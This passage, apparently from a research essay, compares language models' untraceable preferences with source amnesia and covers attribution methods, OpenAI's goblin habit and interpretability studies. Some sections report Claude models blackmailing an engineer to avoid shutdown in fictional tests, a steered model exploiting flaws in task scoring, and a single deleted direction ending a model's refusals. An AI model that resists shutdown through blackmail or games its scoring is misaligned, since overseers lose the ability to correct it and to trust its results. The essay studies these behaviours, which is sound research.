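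The lens worked less well for teachers that hated something. For 19 students of teachers that hated owls, cats or crimson, the hated thing never reached the top ten, and the leading words included "coward" and "stressful". Amjith and colleagues then extended the score to all 36 layers and adjusted it so that no single matrix could dominate the score. The new score ranked "disgusting" first for all 19 students, but for none of the 30 whose teachers loved something and none of the ten in the comparison group. When they removed that word's direction and searched again, repeating this for 20 words, they found the hated thing for 10 of the 19.

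This complicates the earlier picture of students that pick up a topic without an attitude towards it. Students of the cat-hating teacher often named the cat as an animal they loved, yet their weights contained a clear trace of disgust. The disgust was also directed at a particular animal. For 18 of the 19 students, a phrase such as "hate owl" scored higher than "love owl". Training had evidently passed on some of the teacher's attitude, which questions about favourites didn't reveal.

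Another approach, which Amjith and colleagues attribute to Goel and colleagues, is to train an interpreter on many weight changes with known effects, so that it can describe the effect of a new one. Like the introspection adapters in the previous section, this approach depends on a good supply of labelled examples, whereas the weight lens needs none.

Neither method identifies a source. A student trained on essays in praise of owls would presumably also have "owl" near the top of its list, and the weight lens would not show whether essays or numbers were the cause. The score also combines the effects on all possible inputs, so it can't show whether a preference appears only with a particular system prompt.

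### Searching the training data

An investigator usually needs access to a model's training data to find which parts of it are responsible for a preference. The Allen Institute for AI publishes all the training data for its OLMo models, which makes an unusually thorough search possible. *OLMOTRACE* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds passages in a model's reply that also appear word for word in that data. The largest of the three models it covers was trained on 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

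The tool is fast because its index puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other. To build the index, it treats the text from each position in the data onwards as one string and sorts these strings as a dictionary sorts words. For each position in the reply, a single search finds the longest match that begins there. The tool keeps about one match for every 20 tokens, favouring long ones with uncommon words, and shows up to ten documents for each. Tracing a typical reply takes about four and a half seconds.

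A match doesn't show that a document caused the reply. The model may have learned the phrase from other documents, or put it together from common words. Liu and colleagues say that users should not interpret the documents as causes, or even as supporting evidence. The matches are more like leads that a person has to follow up.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) look for documents that support an answer even if the wording differs. To know the right document in advance, they created 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and things that don't exist, and trained nine language models on them. Schacter and colleagues invented facts about Bob Hope's father for the same reason, since there is little doubt about where a person or a model learned a fact the researchers made up.

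Li and colleagues then asked the models questions about the articles and tried to trace each answer to its article. They measured Recall@10, the percentage of cases in which the right article, or an accurate rewriting of it, was among the ten highest-ranked documents. The best of eleven standard text-search methods averaged 37.3%, and a ranking model they trained for the task averaged 52.2%. Its training included "anti-documents", which resemble the right article but lack the fact in question, so it had to learn to distinguish documents that support an answer from those that are merely similar.

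The ranking model's average combines very different scores, 77.2 for straightforward questions but only 17.7 for indirect ones. Much of the help also comes from the question itself. With one of the models, a standard search method found the right article in 4.3 per cent of cases when it used the answer alone, and in 33.3 per cent when it also used the question. A question about an invented town leads to the article on that town whether or not the model was trained on it. Li and colleagues therefore describe a high rank as evidence that a document supports an answer, and do not claim that the document caused the answer.

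### Measuring each example's effect

Influence functions do aim at causes. They estimate how much each training example changed what a model does on some other question, and the simplest version uses only gradients. A training step on example $z$ changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. To a first approximation, the loss on a test question $q$ therefore falls by

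$$\eta\,\nabla L(q) \cdot \nabla L(z)$$

If the product is positive, the training example helped the model with the question. In the one-weight model, suppose the test question has input 1 and target 1. At $w = 0$, its gradient is $-1$, and the gradient for the training example $x = 1$, $y = 2$ is $-2$. Their product is 2, so the formula predicts that the loss will fall by $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. The actual fall is 0.18, from 0.5 to 0.32.

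The example $x = 2$, $y = 1$ also has a gradient of $-2$, so it gets the same score. If only one of these examples was in the training data, the investigator can't tell which from the score, and needs a record of the data before calculating anything.

Li and colleagues mention versions that work from gradients, saved checkpoints or approximations that need less computation. Liu and colleagues accept that influence functions work on a small scale but consider them far too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens. This is a serious objection to using them on pre-training data, but it matters less for fine-tuning on a few thousand number lists, which contain far less text.

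A developer can also make sources easier to find by planning ahead. In source-aware training, which Liu and colleagues credit to Khalifa and colleagues, the developer trains a model to cite documents from its own pre-training data. This is the only method here that tries to give the model itself knowledge of its sources, but it can't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

### What could trace a liking for cats to a list of numbers?

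The number lists are a hard case because nothing in them refers to the preference they produce. The table shows what each method needs and what it could reasonably be expected to find for a student model that has learned to favour cats.

| Method | What it needs | Likely result for the cat student |
|---|---|---|
| Weight lens | Original model and LoRA addition | "Kitten" or "cat", but no source |
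| Text matching | All the training data, with an index | Pages about cats, but not the lists |
| Document ranking | Candidate documents, and examples with known sources | Little of use, since no list supports the answer |
| Influence functions | Training examples and their gradients | The lists, if the estimates are accurate |
| Source-aware training | Preparation before or during training | A citation, if the model links it to cats |

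Text matching would fail to find the source and could mislead. A search for the words in the student's answer, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", might well return a cat lover's web page from the pre-training data. The page would seem a convincing source, although the original model was also trained on it and had no comparable liking for cats.

Influence functions have the best chance because they don't depend on comparing words. A list gets a high score if learning its digits moves the weights in a direction that also makes "cat" more probable, which seems to be how subliminal learning works. But the formula above assumes plain gradient descent, and Blank and colleagues could pass on the preference only with an optimiser such as Adam. If this result holds, the scores would need to account for how Adam rescales each step.

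Ranking individual lists would probably be pointless even with perfect scores. In Nief and colleagues' rank-8 students, training raised the odds of naming the cat about sixfold. If 10,000 lists contributed equally, each would have raised the odds by roughly 0.02 per cent. It would make more sense to compare the total score for the file of number lists with the total for another file, such as one of computer code. Training a second student without the number lists would be a more direct check, and it is practical at this scale.

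Source-aware training would not solve the problem inside the model. A student could learn to associate certain digits with a label such as "file 12" and cite that label when it writes similar digits. But nothing in the training would connect the label to cats, so there would be no obvious reason for the student to cite the file when asked about its favourite animal.

An investigator who found the right file would still have to find the teacher's instruction. Amjith and colleagues report that Nathan Hu, Sanmi Koyejo and Christopher Potts have recovered a teacher's trait from its training data by searching for a suitable prompt. This is plausible because a model given the right instruction can predict the lists more easily. An investigator could use influence scores to trace the preference to the lists, then use such a search to get from the lists to something like the instruction.

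### How OpenAI found the goblins

Developers also have to trace habits they never meant to create. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one in unusual detail. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's replies rose by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The models were using these creatures in metaphors, and later versions did so more often.

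The first useful clue came from records of how people used ChatGPT. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt with instructions to use playful language. This personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of replies but 66.7 per cent of mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as common per reply with it as without it.

The prompt explained some of this but not why the habit was growing, so OpenAI looked at its reward signals, the scores used in training to reinforce some outputs over others. It compared outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't mention them. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with creatures higher, in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked.

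That reward applied only to training with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins also increased without it, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI thinks that reusing some of the models' outputs as examples for later fine-tuning helped spread the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further investigation identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related habits.

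The evidence is consistent, but it comes from OpenAI's description of its own records. The strongest test would be to train the same model without the Nerdy reward and see whether the goblins disappeared, but OpenAI reports no such comparison. It did remove the reward and filter the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to that model's prompt in its coding tool, Codex. The underlying tendency is still there, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

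The goblin habit began under one prompt and spread well beyond it, whereas the students of the wolf-loving teacher lost their preference when the system prompt changed. The goblin habit was also far easier to investigate, because the word "goblin" appears in the outputs, in the examples that earned high rewards and in the later fine-tuning data. If the habit had spread through number lists, a simple word search would have found nothing, though comparing rewards or removing datasets might still have worked.

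### When the source is a text the model has learned

Anthropic has investigated a more serious problem in its Claude 4 models, partly by experiment. In fictional tests, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers whether Anthropic's training had accidentally encouraged this or had failed to prevent it, and favours the second explanation. Most of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, so when the model acted on its own, it fell back on expectations learned in pre-training, probably in part from science fiction about dangerous AI.

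Two findings support this view. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training applied mainly to a character called Claude. Misconduct also fell when the researchers trained a model on invented stories about well-behaved AIs, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a larger experiment, training on stories together with documents about Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

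These experiments provide good evidence about where the improvement came from, because the researchers added the documents themselves and compared the result with a model that had not read them. They provide weaker evidence about where the blackmail came from, because new stories could correct a fault that old stories did not cause. Testing the science-fiction explanation directly would require pre-training a model without those stories, which would be extremely expensive.

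A model can also partly report what the constitution says. Kutasov and colleagues tested models' factual recall of the constitution and found that models learned it better from documents than from chats containing the same information. Across their experimental models, those with better recall also tended to give better answers to open questions about values and do better on the blackmail test, although the researchers had worried that a model might learn to recite the text without acting on it. Anthropic has used these techniques on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

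No comparable text exists for the goblins. A model can recite a source only if the text it learned to produce included that source or a description of it. The Nerdy reward was a score that changed the weights, and it did not teach the models to state that goblins earned higher scores. Later fine-tuning added examples of goblins but, as far as OpenAI describes it, no explanation of them. Only the company's records could connect the habit to the reward.

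As with the models trained to explain their taste in cheese, being able to recite a source isn't the same as being able to identify its effects. Anthropic has since published the constitution, in *Claude's new constitution*, so outsiders can check a model's quotations against it. But the text is now on the web, so future models may also be trained on it in pre-training, and an accurate quotation won't show at which stage a model learned it.

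Kutasov and colleagues also found that their models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe, and the difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can apparently learn what a document says about Claude without fully treating it as a description of itself.

### The record the patient lacks

Experimenters who studied amnesia had a record of what their patients had forgotten, and they needed it even to recognise that something was wrong. A patient who says he read a fact in a newspaper sounds sensible to anyone who doesn't know that an experimenter has just told it to him. Tests of a model's self-reports need an outside record of its training for the same reason.

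The experimenters also knew which part of their record mattered, because they had designed it that way. Researchers who train a student model on number lists know this too. OpenAI, by contrast, had the replies, the rewards and the fine-tuning data, but nobody had set up a comparison in advance, so it had to find out which of many records explained the goblins.

Outside the laboratory, there may be no record of why a patient came to dislike a neighbour. His family might remember a quarrel, but if nobody else was there, the origin is probably lost. A model's developer has much more to work with, because every training example passes through its computers and it can keep copies of them all. It can also save the weights from before and after each stage of training, or repeat a stage without some of the data, neither of which is possible with a person.

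Only people with access to the training records have these advantages. Anyone can search the training data of an OLMo model, but a ChatGPT user could have noticed the goblins for months with no way to connect them to a reward used inside OpenAI.

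## Whether models have separate systems for facts and for values

Amnesia is usually explained by damage around the hippocampus, which stops a person from retaining new facts and events while other parts of the brain still learn what to like and dislike. On this account, a patient prefers the "good guy" without knowing why because the system that learns preferences retained what it learned from the session with the photographs, but the system for facts and events did not.

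Nothing in a language model's training obviously corresponds to this. Fine-tuning applies the same rule to the same network whether the target text is "Rome is the capital of Italy" or "I'd rather have the Colby". Nothing has damaged the model, and nobody has shown that it has one part for facts and another for preferences. A patient and a model could therefore both have preferences they can't explain, but for unrelated reasons.

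This objection is right that the network is trained by one learning rule, but it doesn't follow that the network has no separable parts.

### Separate functions in shared weights

Suppose a tiny model has two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and gives the output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. A question about a fact has the input $(1, 1)$, and a question about a preference has the input $(1, -1)$. With the weights $(3, 1)$, the model outputs 4 for the fact and 2 for the preference.

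Setting the second weight to zero changes both answers to 3. Subtracting $(1, -1)$ from the weights instead leaves $(2, 2)$, which still gives 4 for the fact but gives 0 for the preference. This removes only the preference, even though both weights contributed to both answers. Someone who looked for a single weight that held the preference would not have found one, and might have wrongly concluded that the fact and the preference were inseparable.

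Researchers therefore look for directions in a model's internal activity instead of single weights or units. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found such directions for sycophancy and for an "evil" persona. It also cites Arditi and colleagues, who showed that deleting a single direction is enough to stop a model from refusing requests. Refusal is a trained tendency to avoid something, so at least one such tendency can be removed in much the same way as the preference in the tiny model.

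However, the same subtraction would work if both questions were about facts, such as the capitals of Italy and France. Removing one item while keeping another shows only that they are distinct. Amnesia impairs memory for new facts and events of every kind, and the patients with damage to the amygdala or the hippocampus were informative because each had lost one whole kind of learning. A comparable result in a model would require one intervention that impairs factual knowledge in general but spares preferences, and another that does the reverse.

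### What a model can report and what it does automatically

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a general division of this sort, though not between facts and values. They took the idea from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, including speech. They looked for something similar in Anthropic's models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

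Their method measures how a small change in the model's activity affects what it goes on to write. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, they calculate

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $t'$ is the same token or a later one, and the average covers a thousand prompts. Combining $J_\ell$ with the table that turns the final layer into words gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary. Activity along the direction for "Spanish", for example, makes the model more likely to say "Spanish" at some point. Averaging over many prompts picks out what the model is ready to say in general, rather than what it happens to say in one context. The researchers call the part of the activity made up of a few such directions the J-space, and it never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variation in activity.

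In one experiment, researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction with the one for "French" while the model processed a passage in Spanish. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The same pattern held across eight passages.

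The researchers also split the model's representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space, about 6 or 7 per cent of it, and the rest. They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and then replaced one part of that item's representation with the matching part of another item's. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest.

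A single network trained by one rule can use one version of a piece of information to guide its behaviour and another to determine what it reports. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, point out that the J-space is a set of directions in the same units that carry everything else, whereas their theory predicts that the brain has specialised workspace neurons. They consider this difference largely irrelevant to whether a machine can process information consciously. It is not decisive for memory either, because functions can be separate without occupying separate units.

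But this division does not separate facts from values, because factual knowledge falls on both sides of it, depending on how one asks for it. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token across many layers, the model still did about as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions. On trivia questions it had to answer in its own words, it scored well below Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

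The same is true of evaluation. The model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative with its J-space suppressed. In another test, however, it read that the result of its last choice had made it happy or sad, and had to decide whether to repeat the choice or switch. Swapping the J-space contents between the happy and sad versions reversed its decision, so this choice, which was based on an evaluation, went through the J-space.

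The J-space also involves what a model is processing at the moment, whereas amnesia impairs lasting memory. H.M. could still hold a number in mind about as well as anyone, so suppressing the J-space is more like interfering with that ability than like removing his hippocampus.

One experiment comes closer to the study of memory. Dehaene and Naccache suggested adapting trace conditioning, in which a signal ends a second or two before the event it predicts. They hold that this kind of learning requires conscious access only when there is such a gap. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised a version in which the first word of a sequence determines the last, so that a sequence starting with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired the model's predictions across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent.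 This resembles a dissociation between kinds of human learning, but the model only had to connect words in its prompt, not retain anything from training.

Another of the tests may help explain why the models avoided ingredients they could not name. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage that implied France without naming it, then asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the earlier J-space layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it fail to avoid France about five times as often. Deliberate avoidance therefore seems to need a representation that the model could report. If training has made avoiding garlic automatic, a model should still avoid it after the "garlic" direction is removed from the same layers, which would be fairly easy to check.

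### Park's case that models have only implicit memory

Park (2026), in the ICML paper *Position*, answers the objection differently. He argues that language models learn much as human implicit (non-declarative) memory does, and that they lack the explicit memory that depends on the hippocampus. If he is right, a model can resemble an amnesic patient without having two systems, because it has only the kind of memory that the patient kept. We would then expect it to have preferences without a remembered source.

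Park bases this on four features of how models learn. They learn *gradually*, adjusting their weights over many examples, whereas the hippocampus can store an event after a single exposure. Their coding is *dense*, with activity spread over much of the network, while the hippocampus uses a small set of cells for each memory to keep similar events distinct. Their learning is *driven by error*, much as dopamine signals in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, strengthen or weaken a habit when a reward differs from what the animal expected. They also retrieve what they have learned *automatically*, producing the next word from a prompt without reconstructing any past episode, much as a driver brakes at a red light.

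The third feature has a consequence for source knowledge that is easy to work out. A model assigns each possible token $j$ a score $z_j$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_j$. If the correct token is $y$, the loss changes with each score as follows:

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \mathbf{1}[j = y]$$

The last term is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.10, training pushes that token's score up with a strength of 0.90. If the probability was already 0.99, the strength is only 0.01. Training on a passage that the model already predicts almost perfectly therefore barely changes the model. A person may well remember being told something he already knew, because the conversation was itself an event. Training has no counterpart to this, so a model has almost nothing from which it could later report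 the source of predictable text.

Park says that models lack "episodic metadata" about their knowledge, and he thinks this is one reason they make things up. In his view, knowing the limits of one's knowledge requires keeping track of where it came from.

Calling all of this implicit memory is a problem because models can state facts. A model that says Rome is the capital of Italy has declarative knowledge in the ordinary sense, and it acquired that knowledge through the same kind of weight update as its tastes and style. In people, implicit learning produces skills, habits and reactions, not facts they can state on request. If a single kind of learning gives a model both its facts and its tastes, the human division between statable and unstatable memory doesn't apply to models, whether their memory is classed as declarative or implicit.

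Park considers a rival view of this sort, complementary learning systems theory, which holds that the hippocampus learns quickly and the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly. The theory likens artificial networks to the neocortex, which stores general knowledge. Because the neocortex also learns gradually on this theory, a model's gradual learning can't show that it is more like the basal ganglia than the neocortex.

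Park's best reply is that models often store facts in only one direction. A model trained on "A is B" may fail to answer when asked what B is, and a model that knows two connected facts may fail to combine them. Someone who understood the facts would not usually have this trouble, so the model's knowledge looks more like a habitual response to a particular cue. He adds that fine-tuning tends to damage what a model already knew, whereas the neocortex keeps old knowledge stable.

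Gurnee and colleagues' results are evidence against the strongest version of this argument. They replaced the direction for one country with that for another and asked the model about the country's capital, language and continent. If each fact were a separate response to a separate cue, one replacement should not change all the answers. In their example, swapping France for China changed all three. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap gave the expected answer 76 times, or 101 times when they doubled its strength. The swap is far from reliable, but it shows that answers to different questions can depend on a shared representation.

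Their work also complicates the claim about dense coding. Activity is spread over many units, but the J-space has one direction for every token in the vocabulary, and typically only about 25 of these are active at once. The coding is therefore dense when one counts units but sparse when one counts concepts.

Park accepts that his claim is difficult to refute, since a model that solves a hard problem may have trained on many similar ones. He suggests teaching a model addition and the definition of multiplication, without any multiplication exercises, and seeing whether it can multiply. Until someone runs such a test, "implicit" is a poor description of what models know, although his four features describe well how they learn.

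### A record lost and a record never made

A person with source amnesia may have lost the record of where he learned something, or may never have formed one. Which human condition a model should be compared to depends on which of these is true of the model.

People who develop amnesia in adulthood tend to keep the facts they already knew but find it almost impossible to learn new ones, according to Zhang (2026), in *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings*. The patients who looked at the photographs could follow the biographies because of their older knowledge, but they could not retain the new information. A fine-tuned model, by contrast, can learn and retain new facts, and it doesn't start with a memory of its training session that later disappears.

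Developmental amnesia begins with brain damage in early childhood. Zhang (2026), in *A consequence of failed sequential learning*, summarises the 1997 report by Vargha-Khadem and colleagues that first described it. Their patients had damage to the hippocampus on both sides, but not to the surrounding areas. They had a profound lack of memory for everyday events, yet they developed normal intelligence, language and general knowledge. They had evidently learned many facts without remembering learning them.

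Vargha-Khadem and colleagues took this to mean that only episodic memory fully depends on the hippocampus. Squire and Zola objected that all the patients still had some episodic memory, because they scored above zero on recall tests and some of the hippocampus remained. Even a little episodic memory might be enough to build general knowledge over a childhood. The children's brains might also have adapted to the early damage. These objections weaken the condition as evidence for two separate systems, but they don't change what the patients could and couldn't remember.

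Zhang suggests that the patients store the elements of an experience but lose the links that put them in order. In his computer model, a fast episodic store holds items in a sequence and a slow semantic system learns general concepts, such as zero and one. Recalling an experience requires the sequence, but learning a concept doesn't, because the store can replay its items to the semantic system many times in random order. Recognising an item doesn't require the sequence either, which would explain why one patient with developmental amnesia, studied by Baddeley and colleagues, performed normally on six tests of recognition.

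Fine-tuning looks similar, since developers commonly shuffle the examples and go through them several times. A model can learn what the examples have in common without using their order. But Zhang's semantic system learns from a separate store of individual experiences, and a language model contains no such store. His simulation also uses only a handful of simple patterns, so it shows that his explanation could work but doesn't show that the children's brains work that way.

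The third comparison is with healthy people, almost all of whom know that birds have wings but don't remember learning it. Zhang's review describes the idea that repeated experiences of ducks, robins and crows leave behind a general fact without the times and places. The student model that favours cats after training on number lists is similar, because no single list taught it the preference and so there is no one occasion to remember. But a healthy person can still say where he heard this morning's news, while a model can't identify the source of what it learned even in its last batch of training.

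Developmental amnesia is therefore the best match for a fine-tuned model, because in both, knowledge accumulates from the start without an adequate record of the occasions that produced it. The match is weaker for the grounds of a preference. Someone with developmental amnesia who read the bad guy's biography often enough would presumably learn the facts of what the man had done and forget only the reading. Such a person would be more like Schacter's young man with the head injury than the patients with the photographs.

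Verbatim memorisation is an important exception to the claim that training leaves no record. A model that can reproduce a passage word for word has kept much more than a general tendency, and it could later lose what it memorised. If the model trained on reasons for preferring American cheese lost the reasons but kept the preference, that would resemble adult amnesia more closely than anything in the number-list experiments. Still, a model can memorise what a source says without keeping a record of the occasion on which it learned it, as with the models that cited their constitution.

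### What would make a preference affective

Sofroniew and colleagues list several aspects of human emotion, including the concept of an emotion, the behaviour that expresses it, its basis in the brain, its physical signs and the experience itself. Leaving experience aside, we can ask whether a trained tendency to choose something comes with a bodily response, a positive or negative valence, or motivation to obtain or avoid it.

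A language model has no bodily response. Blessing's patients showed changes in heart rate along with their emotional ratings, but Dehaene and Naccache note that Claude has no body to produce signals of pleasure or pain. It is less clear how much this matters, because Boswell formed preferences without an amygdala, which conditioned sweating seems to require.

The evidence for valence is better. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activity over the stories and subtracted the average across emotions, which gave a direction for "blissful", another for "hostile" and so on. The directions differed mainly in how positive or negative the emotion was. For 45 emotions that people had rated for pleasantness in an earlier study, positions on this scale correlated with the ratings at 0.81.

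The researchers say that this alone shows little, because one would expect text about joy to differ from text about grief. Their more interesting result concerns the model's choices. They offered the model pairs drawn from 64 activities and calculated an Elo score for each activity, as in chess, from how often the model preferred it. Then, for half of the activities, they added an emotion direction while the model was reading about them. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that previously won half its comparisons would now win about 77 per cent with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile".

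The directions therefore influence what the model says it prefers, which is part of what valence does in people, but they are not a separate affective system. Sofroniew and colleagues say their method could extract many other concepts, such as hunger or physical soreness, and they claim no special status for emotions. Adding the "blissful" direction may also mainly make an activity sound more pleasant as the model reads about it, in which case a model with no lasting tastes would still choose it.

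These results also don't show that *fine-tuning* produces preferences with valence, because most of the preferences among the 64 activities existed before the model was trained as an assistant. That training made unsafe and harmful activities less popular, and a further test could check whether this change depends on the emotion directions. Students trained on number lists are a less promising case, since many seemed to pick up a topic without the teacher's attitude toward it.

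Motivation is harder to establish, because asking a model about its preferences isn't enough. An animal that wants food will work for it or put up with something unpleasant to get it. A comparable test would check whether the student that favours cats gives up something else it favours, such as an easier task, to do a task about cats. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion directions can affect conduct. More activity along the "desperate" direction made the model more likely to resort to blackmail in a test scenario, or to exploit flaws in how a task was scored. But these are effects of a general emotion concept, and they don't show that a model with a trained preference will work or give something up to satisfy it.

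Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for an emotional state that persists throughout a conversation and did not find one, which is evidence against a lasting mood but not against a preference. They trained a classifier to detect a character's emotion even when the text did not express it. The classifier did well on dialogues similar to its training data, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

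### A test that tries to remove each and spare the other

To test directly whether a model stores a preference separately from knowledge of where the preference came from, researchers could give it both and then try to remove them one at a time. The design below is a proposal.

Researchers would invent 40 kinds of product, such as teas and soaps, with four made-up brands of each. They would fine-tune a model on examples in which it chooses one brand of each product, and put the examples for each product in one of four files with invented names. Other training documents would state which file the model's taste in tea came from, without mentioning the favoured brand. The researchers would choose each product's favoured brand and file at random, so the model could not infer one from the other. They would also teach the model an unrelated fact about each product, such as which of four towns it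 came from.

After training, the model would answer questions about its favourite brand, the source of its preference and the town, each by choosing one of four letters. All three questions must use the same format because suppressing the J-space harmed trivia answers in the model's own words much more than multiple-choice answers. If researchers asked for the source in words and the preference by letter, they might find a dissociation that came only from the format.

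They would then use 20 of the products to find the directions or components whose removal most harms the model's answers about sources, and test the effect of removing them on the other 20. The test needs different products because further training can probably make a model lose almost any particular answer while keeping another. If the intervention also works on the new products, the researchers would have found something that sources have in common. They would then repeat the procedure to find the directions or components whose removal most harms preferences.

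With four options, a model gets 25 per cent right by guessing. The proportion of an ability that survives is therefore

$$R = \frac{a_{\text{after}} - 0.25}{a_{\text{before}} - 0.25}$$

where $a$ is accuracy, counting a choice of the trained brand as correct. If accuracy about sources fell from 0.85 to 0.40, a quarter of that ability would survive. If accuracy about preferences fell only from 0.85 to 0.79, nine-tenths would survive.

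| Can they remove source knowledge alone? | Can they remove the preference alone? | What this would show |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model relies on at least partly separate mechanisms for the two |
| Yes | No | Source knowledge may be separate, or merely easier to damage |
| No | Yes | The preference may be easier to damage, or may depend on something that source knowledge also needs |
| No | No | The two share most of what they need, or the method is too crude to separate them |

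The second outcome would look most like the patients with the photographs, but a single system could easily produce it. Suppose every answer depends on the strength of one signal, which starts at 10. Naming a source requires a strength of 6, while choosing a brand requires only 3. Damage that halves the signal to 5 would remove source knowledge and leave the preference. Weakening the signal could never remove the preference and leave source knowledge, so finding both kinds of removal would rule out this explanation.

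Existing results give some reason to expect that reports and behaviour will be hard to separate. The steering vector that made a model gamble also made it describe itself as a gambler. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, and its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted. Removing the concepts that this training had added to the J-space undid much of the improvement. But in both cases the model was reporting what it does or ought to do. A statement that its taste in tea came from a particular file doesn't indicate which tea to choose, so the statement and the choice are less likely to share a representation.

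Even the first outcome can't be interpreted without the question about towns. If the intervention that removes source knowledge also removes knowledge of the towns but spares the preferences, the model would have something like the division between facts and values that researchers infer from amnesia. If knowledge of the towns survives along with the preferences, the model has a separable mechanism for statements about its own training, and the human division would not describe it correctly.
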